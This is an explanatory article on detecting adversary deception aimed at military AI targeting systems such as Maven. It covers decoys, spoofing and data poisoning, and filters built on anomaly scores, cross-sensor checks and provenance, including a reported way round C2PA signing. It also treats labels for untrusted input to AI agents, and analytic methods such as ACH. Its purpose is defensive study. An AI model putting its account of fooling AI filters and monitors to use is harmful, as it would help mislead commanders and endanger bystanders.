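# Warning commanders when an adversary is deceiving their AI systems

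## What a deception alert is and what it must catch

Strategic deception is a planned effort to make an enemy commander believe something false and act on it. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies wanted German commanders to expect the invasion at Calais, so they sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft over Calais as over Normandy and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there. *警惕作战筹划中的“数据风险”* ("Beware of data risks in operational planning"; Xu and Shi [许 and 史], 2021), an article in the newspaper of China's armed forces, describes this as a case of deception by data. The Allied planners had to convince the officers who counted the flights and the generals who read the counts, but software now does much of that counting and some of the reading.

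Such software is a decision support system, which turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human who decides. An enemy who misleads it may mislead the commander without directly fooling any analyst. A deception alert is a warning to a human that an input or assessment may result from deception. A circuit-breaker is a rule that pauses or restricts a decision after an alert until someone completes a specified check.

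### From sensor to commander

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on US practice by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how one of these systems might handle a target. A satellite photographs vehicles hidden at a suspected site, listening equipment picks up conversations between enemy commanders, and nearby civilians post on social media about unusual military movement. The software combines these reports into a ranked list of targets for analysts, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of likely harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in place. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a legal officer must weigh the risk of losing the target against the risk to bystanders.

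In a 2020 article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, Jacob Simpson describes the algorithms that produce such a list. Separate algorithms process images, text and signals. Another merges their outputs into one picture, further software predicts what the enemy will do, and a final algorithm recommends a response. An error at one stage carries into every later stage.

False information can enter this chain at several points. The earliest is the scene itself, where an adversary can place a decoy, a physical object or signal made to look like a real target or activity. A satellite that photographs an inflatable launcher takes an accurate picture of a fake. Spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine, enters at the receiver. A radio conversation may be staged, or a position report may be sent from somewhere other than the location it gives. Fabricated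 media and documents enter with the text and pictures. In the example above, a forged civilian post would look like another eyewitness report of the vehicles.

Data poisoning, by contrast, corrupts the data from which an AI system learns or retrieves information, and it can happen long before the day of the decision. The software may then misread the photograph, the intercept and the post even if all three are genuine. Simpson adds a slower variant, in which the enemy shapes the intelligence assessments made of it. Nobody has data from future wars, so developers must train these systems largely on simulations that rest on such assessments. The enemy can therefore shape the training data without breaking into a computer.

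However the adversary deceives the system, the commander sees an entry on a list with a confidence level beside it. The confidence level offers little protection, because an image classifier that is 95 percent confident it sees a launcher may be right that the object looks like one even if it is a decoy.

### The scale of the problem

The Maven Smart System shows how much information now travels along this path. The US government owns it and the software company Palantir develops it. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in October a new licence opened the system to every Marine Corps command,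 including the reserves. NATO bought Maven in 2025 and announced in June 2026 that it was fully ready for use, according to *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals, according to Palantir demonstrations described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. It also processes about 6 million pages of text a day, officials told Terrill. Users see all of this through one interface, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A single interface is convenient, but it may remove some chances to notice a discrepancy, because two analysts with different tools sometimes disagree for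 good reason.

Officials say that US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, and that it helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The head of the US agency for satellite intelligence has put its capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. These figures come from officials who champion the system, and they don't show how many recommendations rested on a false input.

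### Unusual, false and planned

A filter on this flow of data might notice an unusual input, a false input or an enemy plan to deceive. People often confuse these three things, and much of the subject's difficulty arises because none of them implies the others.

An anomaly score measures how far an input is from what the system normally receives. Plenty of honest inputs score high, for example because a sensor is failing or because the place or season has changed. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper also cites models of shopping and traffic that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War changes habits even faster, so honest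 data look unusual on the days when a commander most needs the system.

Here, an input is false when somebody has made or altered it to misrepresent the world, so a wrong reading from a broken sensor does not count. False inputs can look ordinary, and the people who make them try hard to ensure that they do. One Chinese company, for example, advertises inflatable, full-scale radar vehicles with moving parts that an operator controls remotely. A false input also does not prove that somebody is carrying out a plan to make the enemy commander believe a particular story. A bored civilian can post a fake picture of a tank column, and a crew can disguise its own vehicle simply to survive.

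A plan to deceive can also succeed without any false input. Xu and Shi recount the ancient Chinese battle of Maling, in which the strategist Sun Bin had his invading army build 100,000 cooking stoves on the first day, 50,000 on the next and 30,000 on the day after. The opposing general, Pang Juan, concluded that more than half the army had deserted. He gave chase, ran into an ambush and died. The stoves were real and the numbers were right, but Sun Bin had made the number of stoves a misleading guide to the number of soldiers. The flights over Calais were also real, and the aircraft dropped real bombs. A filter that tested each report for authenticity would have passed the reports of both the stoves and the flights.

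Simpson also notes that a system which keeps learning from live data can come to treat abnormal behaviour as normal if the change is gradual enough. A low anomaly score is therefore weak evidence that the enemy is not deceiving the system when the enemy has had time to prepare.

### What an alert and a circuit-breaker do

A deception alert has to tell an officer that someone may have arranged what the system is reporting, not just that something is strange. It can concern a single input (this launcher may be a decoy) or a whole assessment (the enemy may want us to expect an attack in the north). What the officer should do next depends on the reason for the alert. The officer can often use a second sensor to check whether a launcher is real, but that won't show whether the enemy put a real launcher there to be seen.

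A circuit-breaker adds to the warning by delaying some decisions until a check is made. Its designers have to decide which alerts trigger it, which decisions it delays, what check ends the delay and who may override it. For example, a strike might wait until an analyst who has not seen the recommendation examines the original image, while surveillance of the site continues. Such arrangements are sometimes called "cognitive circuit-breakers". The term is a loose label, not the name of an established device, and it covers designs from several fields, including warning displays, enforced delays, software that withholds a recommendation and rules requiring a second opinion.

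The memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways makes a similar recommendation, that human operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. This review would always be required, with no alert to trigger it, and would be hard to sustain at the system's pace. According to Tom's Hardware, one US Army corps reportedly used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A circuit-breaker is meant to reserve scrutiny for the cases that most need it, so its usefulness depends on how well the alert identifies them.

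Pausing also carries risk, as in the memo's example, where the target was about to move. An enemy may also want the delay itself. Simpson, writing in The Forge, treats distrust as a central aim of deceiving military AI, because a commander who second-guesses every recommendation decides slowly.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Evaluating a deception filter requires three numbers. The hit rate is the share of real deceptions that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest inputs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all examined inputs that are deceptive, which doesn't depend on the filter. The table gives invented counts for a filter that has examined 1,000 inputs.

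| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest inputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All inputs | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate of deception is 20 in 1,000 inputs, or 2 percent. The filter caught 16 of the 20 deceptions, a hit rate of 80 percent, and flagged 49 of the 980 honest inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Most of its flags still fell on honest inputs because there were so many more of them.

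An experimenter can fill in every cell of the table because he planted the deceptions himself, but nobody can do this in war. The four missed deceptions look like the 931 honest inputs beside them until something goes wrong, and perhaps even afterwards. The enemy also sets the base rate of deception and can raise it on the day of an attack. The first row also depends on what the tester counts as deception. Pang Juan's scouts would have given a filter no false reports to catch, so a test that counted only false reports would have left out the deception that killed him.

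### Forces that plan to deceive machines

Several armed forces, or writers close to them, now treat an opponent's AI as a target for deception in its own right. Xu and Shi predicted in 2021 that data deception would spread from people to machines. They urged Chinese forces to become good at making and using bad data to hide their intentions and disrupt the enemy's decisions. Most of their article, though, warns Chinese commanders that they are vulnerable to the same deception.

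The idea has since become more systematic. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025), a newsletter on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), reports that in May 2025 the same newspaper published a call for "anti-AI warfare" strategies against adversaries such as the United States. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), an article on the news site Defense One, describes a PLA concept for attacking data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include junk inputs and vehicles with altered radar, heat and visual signatures. Attacks on algorithms exploit weak spots in the models, and attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up processors.

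The PLA has tried some of this in training. Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the attacking Blue force appeared to wipe out Red's artillery. Much of what Blue hit was decoy guns and imitated unit signatures. Blue had revealed its own positions by firing, and Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The account comes from the winning Red commander, and it does not separate the failure of Blue's AI-assisted targeting from the failure of its ordinary sensors. PLA writers also want officers to practise spotting and overruling bad advice from their own machines. It is unclear how far the PLA has progressed. In newspaper articles that Morris and colleagues summarise, writers complain of commanders who lack data skills or rely too heavily on automation.

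Interest in deceiving machines extends beyond China. In a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang (張), in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, recommends using data pollution and tactical lures against Chinese military AI. The PLA is seeking many systems that could be targeted this way. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by a Georgetown University research centre of thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, found requests for decision support systems and for software to fuse data from many sensors.

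The US Department of Defense has asked companies to build decoy phones. Its solicitation, open from 23 September to 21 October 2026, concerns "digital exhaust", the location data and device identifiers that mobile phones give off automatically. An adversary who collects this data can learn a unit's daily routine and notice changes to it, such as preparations for a mission. Military Times reports that the department wants a device weighing under two pounds that generates the phone signals of at least two invented people, and eventually four or more, for up to 36 hours. The signals must "mimic realistic patterns of life to defeat automated network analysis". At a minimum they must defeat basic traffic analysis, and the eventual goal is to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI.

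The solicitation asks for a design first and a prototype later, so it is evidence of intent rather than of a working capability. But the idea has a forerunner in *Military Decoys for the Digital Age* (Tschimben, Bates and colleagues, 2024), which used Wi-Fi records from a university campus as a stand-in for cellular data. The study used a mathematical method to break activity down into a few recurring patterns, then built models of network use from them. Three decoy devices around the campus generated real traffic from those models. The decoy phones in the solicitation would go further by giving each false signal a believable owner with a daily routine, so an anomaly detector looking for breaks in routine would find nothing unusual.

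## Filters that check the data

A filter can check the data for signs of deception before anyone considers what the enemy is planning. An anomaly score compares an input with past data, a cross-sensor check compares it with data from other sources, and a provenance check traces where it came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies, recommends some form of all three.

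### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score needs a description of normal data. Suppose a unit watches supply convoys and records two numbers for each, the count of trucks and the count of radio transmissions in an hour. In this invented example, the average convoy has 20 trucks and makes 40 transmissions. The standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is 5 trucks and 10 transmissions. Larger convoys usually transmit more, with a correlation of 0.8. For each new convoy the filter computes

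d² = (x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)

Here x is the list of measurements for the new convoy and μ is the list of averages, so x−μ is the convoy's difference from the average on each measurement. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair rises and falls together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, works like dividing by the normal variation. The superscript T turns the column of differences into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number, d², the squared distance. With only one measurement, d² is the squared difference divided by the variance, so a reading two standard deviations from the average scores 4.

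Suppose two convoys each have 25 trucks, and one makes 50 transmissions while the other makes 30. Both differ from the average by five trucks and ten transmissions, but the first scores 1.1 and the second scores 10, because big convoys ordinarily transmit a lot. Separate limits on trucks and transmissions would miss this difference.

Someone also has to choose the score above which the filter raises a flag. Researchers usually score many honest inputs and set the threshold so that 95 percent of them pass. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes this method. It fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, but only while honest inputs keep resembling the ones used to set the threshold. If the counts for the convoys follow a bell curve, the threshold would be about 6, so the filter would flag the quiet convoy.

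Images need an extra step, because comparing pixels one by one reveals little about what a picture shows. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applies the same distance inside a neural network already trained to classify images. Such a network turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to pick a class. The researchers ran the training images through the network, recorded the features just before the final output and averaged them for each class. In a military classifier, this would give one average for launchers, another for tanks and another for trucks. The researchers then calculated a single Σ from the scatter of images around their own class's average. A new image's score is its distance from the nearest class average. The method requires no retraining, so an armed force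 could add it to a network it had bought if the supplier gave access to the features.

The distance can help identify unfamiliar objects that the classifier labels with high confidence. A classifier trained to separate launchers from tanks may place an object unlike either far on the launcher side of the dividing line. It will then assign high confidence to the launcher label, even though the object's features are far from those of any real launcher.

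Anomaly scores can catch crude forgeries, corrupted files, failing sensors and images of unfamiliar terrain. They can also prompt staff to investigate. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, imagines a model that flags a group of armoured vehicles as too scattered for defence and too irregular for attack. The staff wonder whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable nearby, so they look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation.

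*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a basic weakness of this method with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When the network was shown dogs, the distance score separated them from the familiar classes barely better than chance. Its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it produced similar features for both. Training a network to tell launchers from trucks likewise doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a steel launcher from an inflatable one. A force that has pictures of the inflatable can train a network to recognise it, but Li and colleagues found that the features best suited to exposing one kind of unfamiliar image did worse on others. Training on known decoys may therefore help little with new ones.

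Images with little variation, such as a plain black square, can cause a different failure. The formula assumes that features scatter around each class average in a bell curve, but Müller and Hein found that in many networks they do not. Plain images tend to produce small feature values and can pass as normal. Rescaling every list of features to the same length largely fixes this and improved detection across the networks they tested.

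Slow change is harder to deal with, because operators have to update μ and Σ as legitimate data drift. The NSA guidance suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. This is sensible advice against an attacker in a hurry, but not against the gradual shift that Simpson described.

### Cross-sensor checks

A decoy that looks real on camera may look fake on another kind of sensor. A cross-sensor check tests whether independent sources give consistent readings of the same object or event. Even without deception, these readings never match exactly, so the filter needs an estimate of how much they normally differ.

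Suppose a ground radar and a drone's camera each measure how far along a road a vehicle is. The radar's typical error is 30 metres and the camera's is 40. If the errors are independent, their squares add to 30² + 40² = 2,500, and the expected difference between the two measurements is the square root of that, 50 metres. This is less than the 70 metres you would get by adding the errors, because they partly cancel about half the time. A gap of 60 metres is only 1.2 times the expected difference. A gap of 200 metres is four times the expected difference, and ordinary bell-curve errors would produce one at least that large about once in 16,000 comparisons. A filter that allows up to three times the expected difference, or 150 metres, will pass the 60-metre gap and flag the 200-metre one. Such a filter applies the anomaly score to the disagreement between two sources.

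Engineers already use this calculation for other purposes. In *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026), the tracking software predicts where each vehicle should be, takes the difference between that prediction and each new reading, and scales it by the expected errors. It accepts the reading only if the result is within a limit. A reading that matches no known vehicle starts a new tentative track. A tracker like this might therefore add a false position to the picture as a new vehicle, without warning anybody.

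PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, comes closer to a deception alert. It ignores a reading that is too far from its prediction and uses a long run of rejected readings to detect spoofing or a faulty sensor, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025). *SpoofTrackBench* (2025) describes a design that compares radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast and with mobile-network signals. The design displays a warning to the operator when, for example, a suspicious radar track has no matching broadcast.

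Small displacements often go undetected. In the example above, a spoofer who shifts one reading by 100 metres will trigger the 150-metre limit only about one time in six. If the filter averages four readings from each sensor, the expected difference falls to 25 metres and the limit to 75, so the filter will catch the same shift about five times in six. However, averaging takes time and only helps if the errors are independent from one reading to the next. It also cannot expose a real launcher that the enemy has deliberately placed where it will be seen.

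The two sources must also be independent, or the same error can affect both. Suppose both sensors are on the same drone and calculate the vehicle's position from the drone's own satellite-navigation fix. If a spoofer shifts this fix by 500 metres, both reports shift by 500 metres, and the filter finds excellent agreement on a false position. Even separate sensors help only if the enemy has not fooled them all. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, notes that such checks rely on this assumption.

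Hidden links between sources also create false confidence when software merges their reports. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a simple case in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. If the software assumes that they are independent, it will give the merged estimate a variance of one half. But if one estimate is a copy of the other, the true variance is still 1. A cautious method called covariance intersection assumes nothing about how the errors are related and leaves the variance at 1, but it also loses the real gain in precision when the sources are independent.

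Links between data streams are easy to overlook. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that two streams may rely on the same map, or that one may already contain measurements from the other. It recommends comparing actual errors with predicted ones over time, because a persistent mismatch suggests a missed link.

Written reports present the same problem. For developers who train AI on web data, the NSA guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to corrupt many sites. But the number of sites means little if they copy one another or share an owner. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical military exercise in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the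 briefing to propose an urgent response. The label "exercise" disappears along the way. The officer who receives all three has three consistent accounts of an event that never happened, and cannot tell that they share a source without knowing where each came from.

### Signatures and custody records

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The record usually starts with a digital signature. When a camera signs a photograph, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with the secret key and that the file still matches the hash. A certificate ties the public key to a named owner.

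The best-known civilian standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its Content Credentials attach signed statements to a file, recording who or what made it, when, and how it has been edited. C2PA also maintains lists of trusted signers and time-stamping services, because a signature proves little if anyone can issue a certificate (C2PA, 2025).

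A custody record tracks what happens to data after it is first signed. The NSA guidance recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them, with each change to the data signed by whoever made it. Pfaff mentions a related technique called data entanglement, which links records so that altering one requires altering others, which makes tampering easier to notice.

These measures catch forged senders and changes to data in storage or transit, including some kinds of data poisoning. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some owners let their addresses lapse. An attacker can buy these and replace the images, in one case for as little as $60, according to the NSA guidance. A developer who checks each downloaded image against its original hash will notice the swap. But if the attacker corrupts a page before anyone computes the hash, the corrupted version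 will match the hash and pass the check.

A signature proves where data came from, but not that what it shows is real. If a friendly drone films an inflatable decoy launcher, the signature is valid, the time and place are correct and the custody record is complete, even though the launcher is fake. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) says more generally that this kind of metadata does not by itself show whether content is "true".

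Even proof of origin can fail. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the C2PA standard did not meet its own security goals. The paper describes how a photographer got a genuine Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The paper also found that an attacker could replace timestamps without detection, and that the standard lets some information, such as location, sit outside the protected part of the file. A targeting officer needs to know time and place above all. The paper advises against relying on the standard yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. A military system with its own keys and stricter checks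 might not share these faults, but it would have to solve the same problems, including what to do when the enemy captures a camera.

Most of what an armed force collects has no signature. Image credentials are voluntary, and screenshots and re-encoding strip them out, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats their presence as evidence but draws no conclusion from their absence. Watermarks and stored fingerprints of the image can help to recover lost credentials, but a filter that treated every unsigned picture as suspect would still flag pictures from nearly every honest civilian. The enemy does not sign its radio conversations either. A signature can show which friendly receiver recorded a conversation, but not whether the enemy staged it. Signatures are more useful for signals that a force or its allies transmit, including those of some navigation satellites.

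### Labels that survive a summary

A custody record can also break when a language model summarises a document, because the summary is new text. Ordinary tracking software follows data as they move between locations in a computer's memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why such tracking is not enough for AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software. An agent may reword untrusted text beyond recognition, or use it to choose a later action without copying any of it.

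*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft design that labels data as trusted or untrusted. If the model reads anything untrusted, its output becomes untrusted too. A separate program then blocks consequential actions, such as sending an email outside the organisation, while untrusted material is present. Because the model does not enforce this rule, a document that tricks the model still cannot create an exception. The design can also hide a document from the main model and have an isolated second model extract only an answer in a fixed format.

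In a targeting system, a summary that drew on a public post would keep the post's low-trust label. That label could trigger a software circuit-breaker that kept the target off the strike list until an analyst had checked whether the post was true.

If one untrusted input makes the whole output untrusted, a system with more than 150 sources, like Maven, may end up labelling almost everything untrusted. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined AI calls in open-source programs and found that 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no effect on the output. The paper's tool estimates which inputs the output used by reading the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each part of a text. When set to miss about 1 percent of the real connections between inputs and outputs, the tool removed between 44 and 66 percent of the false ones. The 1 percent is an average,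 and it holds only if new material resembles the material used to calibrate the tool. An enemy who writes some of the new material can try to make it different.

Eurasia Review recommends deliberately removing a label during an exercise and measuring what reaches a human, to test whether labels survive. The concern predates AI. In November 1979 the US air-defence command sent out a recorded missile-attack scenario by mistake, and aircraft took off in response. According to Eurasia Review, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes.

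### Machine detection and ground truth

The reasons for relying first on machines are volume and speed. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory described a future city with millions of connected devices per square kilometre. They expected attention to become scarcer than communications capacity, and assigned fact-checking and filtering to software. Attacks on a single AI model are very hard to detect by looking at that model alone, so they wanted systems to compare different kinds of data and different models.

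In *Anchoring Intelligence*, published in the defence publication War on the Rocks, Krohley (2025) writes that a single AI system can now run thousands of fake accounts, each with its own history, and produce satellite images of deployments that never happened. He argues that human analysts will be too slow to find the fakes, so the US military should use its own AI agents to do it, an approach he calls "machine-versus-machine".

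But Krohley does not think machine detection will be enough. He argues that once AI can fake grassroots movements and satellite images, the only reliable remedy is "human observation of ground truth", meaning knowledge from people who have been there. In his view, US forces have treated soldiers as sensors that collect data and seldom trusted them to interpret what they saw. He wants soldiers to be trained to write structured assessments that AI systems can use, and academics to work beside front-line units to make the analysis more rigorous.

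The volume of targeting recommendations is a strong argument for machine filters. Nobody can send an observer to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, and observers can seldom reach places deep in enemy territory. But a filter that examines the same images as the targeting software may share its blind spots. An observer who has walked up to a suspected launcher and touched it provides a different kind of evidence, and the enemy would have to fool the observer separately.

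Human observers can be deceived too. Pang Juan was misled even though his scouts counted Sun Bin's stoves correctly. An enemy can also stage a scene for a visitor or plant an informant. Krohley's article includes no measurements, and it focuses more on understanding civilian populations than on verifying targets. I would combine the two proposals by having software screen every input and having the few available observers check the flagged inputs and a random sample of the rest.

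 The random sample matters because observers who visit only flagged sites will never discover what the filter misses.

### How the layers combine, and what they cost

The table compares how each filter would probably handle five deceptions.

| Deception | Anomaly score | Cross-sensor check | Signature and custody record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered after leaving a friendly camera | Catches crude changes | Catches it if another sensor covered the scene | Catches it |
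| Inflatable launcher filmed by a friendly drone | Misses a good copy | Catches it if another sensor measures something the copy lacks, such as engine heat | Misses it |
| False navigation signal that moves a drone's reported position | Catches a sudden jump | Catches a shift well above the expected error | Catches it only if the real signal carries a signature |
| Forged civilian post | Misses a well-written one | Catches it if an independent source covers the event | Cannot separate it from honest unsigned posts |
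| Real Allied flights over Calais | Flags them as unusual | Misses them | Misses them |

The flag in the last row would not have helped the Germans, because it would have drawn their attention to the wrong place.

A designer must decide how many filters have to object before the system issues an alert. Suppose three filters each have a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and that their errors are independent. If any one of them can trigger an alert, the combined hit rate rises to 99 percent, but the false-alarm rate rises to 14 percent. If all three must object, false alarms almost vanish, but the hit rate falls to 51 percent. In practice, the hit rate when any one filter can trigger an alert would be lower than 99 percent, because an enemy whose decoy passes one filter has often worked on the others too.

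Anomaly scores take little extra computation once the classifier has processed an image. Most of the effort goes into collecting data free of deception for each region, season and sensor, and resetting the threshold when any of these changes. Computing power can still be a constraint at the front. Kott and Stump point out that small sensors and handheld radios have little electrical power to spare, and that enemy jamming limits how much work they can pass to distant computers.

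Provenance requires signing keys in every sensor, a way to cancel those keys if an enemy captures the sensor, and software that preserves the record at each step. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but tracking labels through AI summaries takes longer. Xu and colleagues report 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call for their tool, compared with about 13 seconds per input when a second language model does the labelling. If each of Maven's 6 million pages a day needed one check, the work would occupy at most 14 copies of the tool around the clock, or about 900 copies of the second model.

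Cross-sensor checks need little computing but a lot of equipment, because two different sensors must observe the same place at nearly the same time. Sending a second drone to check a suspected mobile launcher for engine heat takes the drone away from another task. A human observer may need days to reach the site, and by then the launcher, whether real or an inflatable decoy, may be gone.

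## Filters that reason about the enemy's plan

A check on authenticity would have passed the Allied flights over Calais, because they were real. To recognize the deception, a German officer would have had to work out what the Allies would show him if they meant to land somewhere else. Heavy flying over Calais was just as consistent with a plan to invade Normandy while keeping the defenders at Calais as with a plan to invade Calais itself. Some methods turn this reasoning into a procedure in which analysts list the plans the enemy might have, including deceptive ones, and work out what they would expect to see under each.

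### Four ways to miss a deception

*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, describes four errors that keep analysts from detecting deception. Analysts may miss an anomaly, meaning evidence that conflicts with what they currently believe, or dismiss it as irrelevant. They may notice it but blame a gap in collection or a processing error. They may fail to recognise it as a sign of a deception tactic. Or they may suspect a trick but never connect it with the enemy's strategic goals, so they don't test the suspicion against all the evidence. A report can be anomalous in this sense even if its anomaly score is low.

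Stech and Elsässer attribute these errors to the rarity of deception. Mental shortcuts that work for common events can fail badly for rare ones. An analyst who blames the sensor for every odd reading will usually be right, which makes the habit hard to break.

### Looking for what does not fit

To keep analysts from explaining anomalies away, R. V. Jones, who led British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, advised them to examine an anomaly through several channels, such as intercepted signals, images and published material, and at both higher and lower resolution. He also advised them to look at how much the data vary, as well as at the average. Suppose a real headquarters averages about 200 radio messages a day but sends anywhere from 120 to 300, depending on events. A deception unit working from a script might match that average but give itself away by sending between 195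 and 205 every day, which is too regular.

Jones also recommended experiments that force the enemy to reveal more. American codebreakers ran one before the battle of Midway in 1942. They had intercepted Japanese plans for an attack on a place code-named AF and wanted to confirm that AF was Midway Island. The garrison radioed, without encryption, that it was short of water. Japanese listeners then told Tokyo that AF was short of water.

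Barton Whaley and J. Busby proposed a more general search for incongruities. Their theory, summarised in Reid and Black's *Toward a holistic model of deception*, lists nine things that a deceiver may hide or reveal: pattern, players, intention, payoff, place, time, strength, style and channel. Under their "plus-minus rule", a clue may be something that should not be there or something that is missing. For example, an inflatable launcher might have a visible seam and no engine heat. In their "Ombudsman method", an investigator looks into irrelevances, discrepancies and misdirection, relying partly on intuition.

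Reid and Black interviewed 19 specialists in deception for their own model. They call this approach promising but did not measure how often it works. The nine categories make a good checklist, but honest military operations are also full of discrepancies, so analysts still need a way to decide how much each discrepancy matters.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) at the CIA in the 1970s to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. Analysts list all the reasonable hypotheses and the significant evidence and assumptions, then use a matrix to judge how each item bears on every hypothesis. They try to disprove each hypothesis and favour the one with the least evidence against it. They then check how far their tentative conclusions depend on a few critical items, and report the results along with future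 observations that would suggest events are taking a different course.

A simplified matrix for the Normandy case might look like this. The last row is invented.

| Evidence | Landing at Calais | Landing in Normandy, no deception | Landing in Normandy, feint at Calais |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy flights over Calais | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Some flights over Normandy | Fits | Fits | Fits |
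| Landing craft gathering opposite Normandy | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

The flights over Normandy fit every hypothesis, so they do not help the analyst choose. Only the hypothesis in the last column also fits the other two items. Without that column, those two items would point in opposite directions, and the analyst might call the evidence mixed.

This also shows the danger of a deception hypothesis loose enough to explain any evidence. An analyst has to describe the supposed plan in enough detail that some observations would count against it. A feint at Calais, for example, requires the enemy to keep most of his real landing craft somewhere else.

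### The krypton example

Stech and Elsässer think ACH can make analysts easier to deceive. In their view, it encourages analysts to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, without asking how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. A deceiver can exploit this by producing evidence that people associate with a plan but that could appear without it.

Their example is an analyst who detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. The analyst believes krypton is a by-product of uranium enrichment and concludes that the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. (Krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent reactor fuel rather than enrichment, but the logic is the same.) But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so a country with many pipelines may release it for that reason.

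Bayes' rule gives the correct calculation. If H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence,

P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) / [P(E|H)P(H) + P(E|not H)P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the analyst's belief before seeing the evidence. P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E|not H) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. The original example has no numbers, so suppose the prior is 10 percent and a country with a programme has a 90 percent chance of showing krypton.

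If there were 1,000 such countries, 100 would have a programme, and 90 of these would show krypton. If only 5 percent of the other 900 show it, that adds 45 countries, and the chance that a country with krypton has a programme is 90 in 135, or 67 percent. But if pipelines are common and 60 percent of the 900 show krypton, that adds 540 countries, and the chance is 90 in 630, or 14 percent. The likelihood ratio, which is P(E|H) divided by P(E|not H), is 18 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

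Stech and Elsässer suggest that a country might also release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours. If pipelines are rare but one innocent country in five would bluff like this, krypton would appear in 24 percent of innocent countries, and the chance of a real programme would fall from 67 to 29 percent. The possibility of a bluff therefore makes the evidence much weaker, even though most innocent countries would not bluff.

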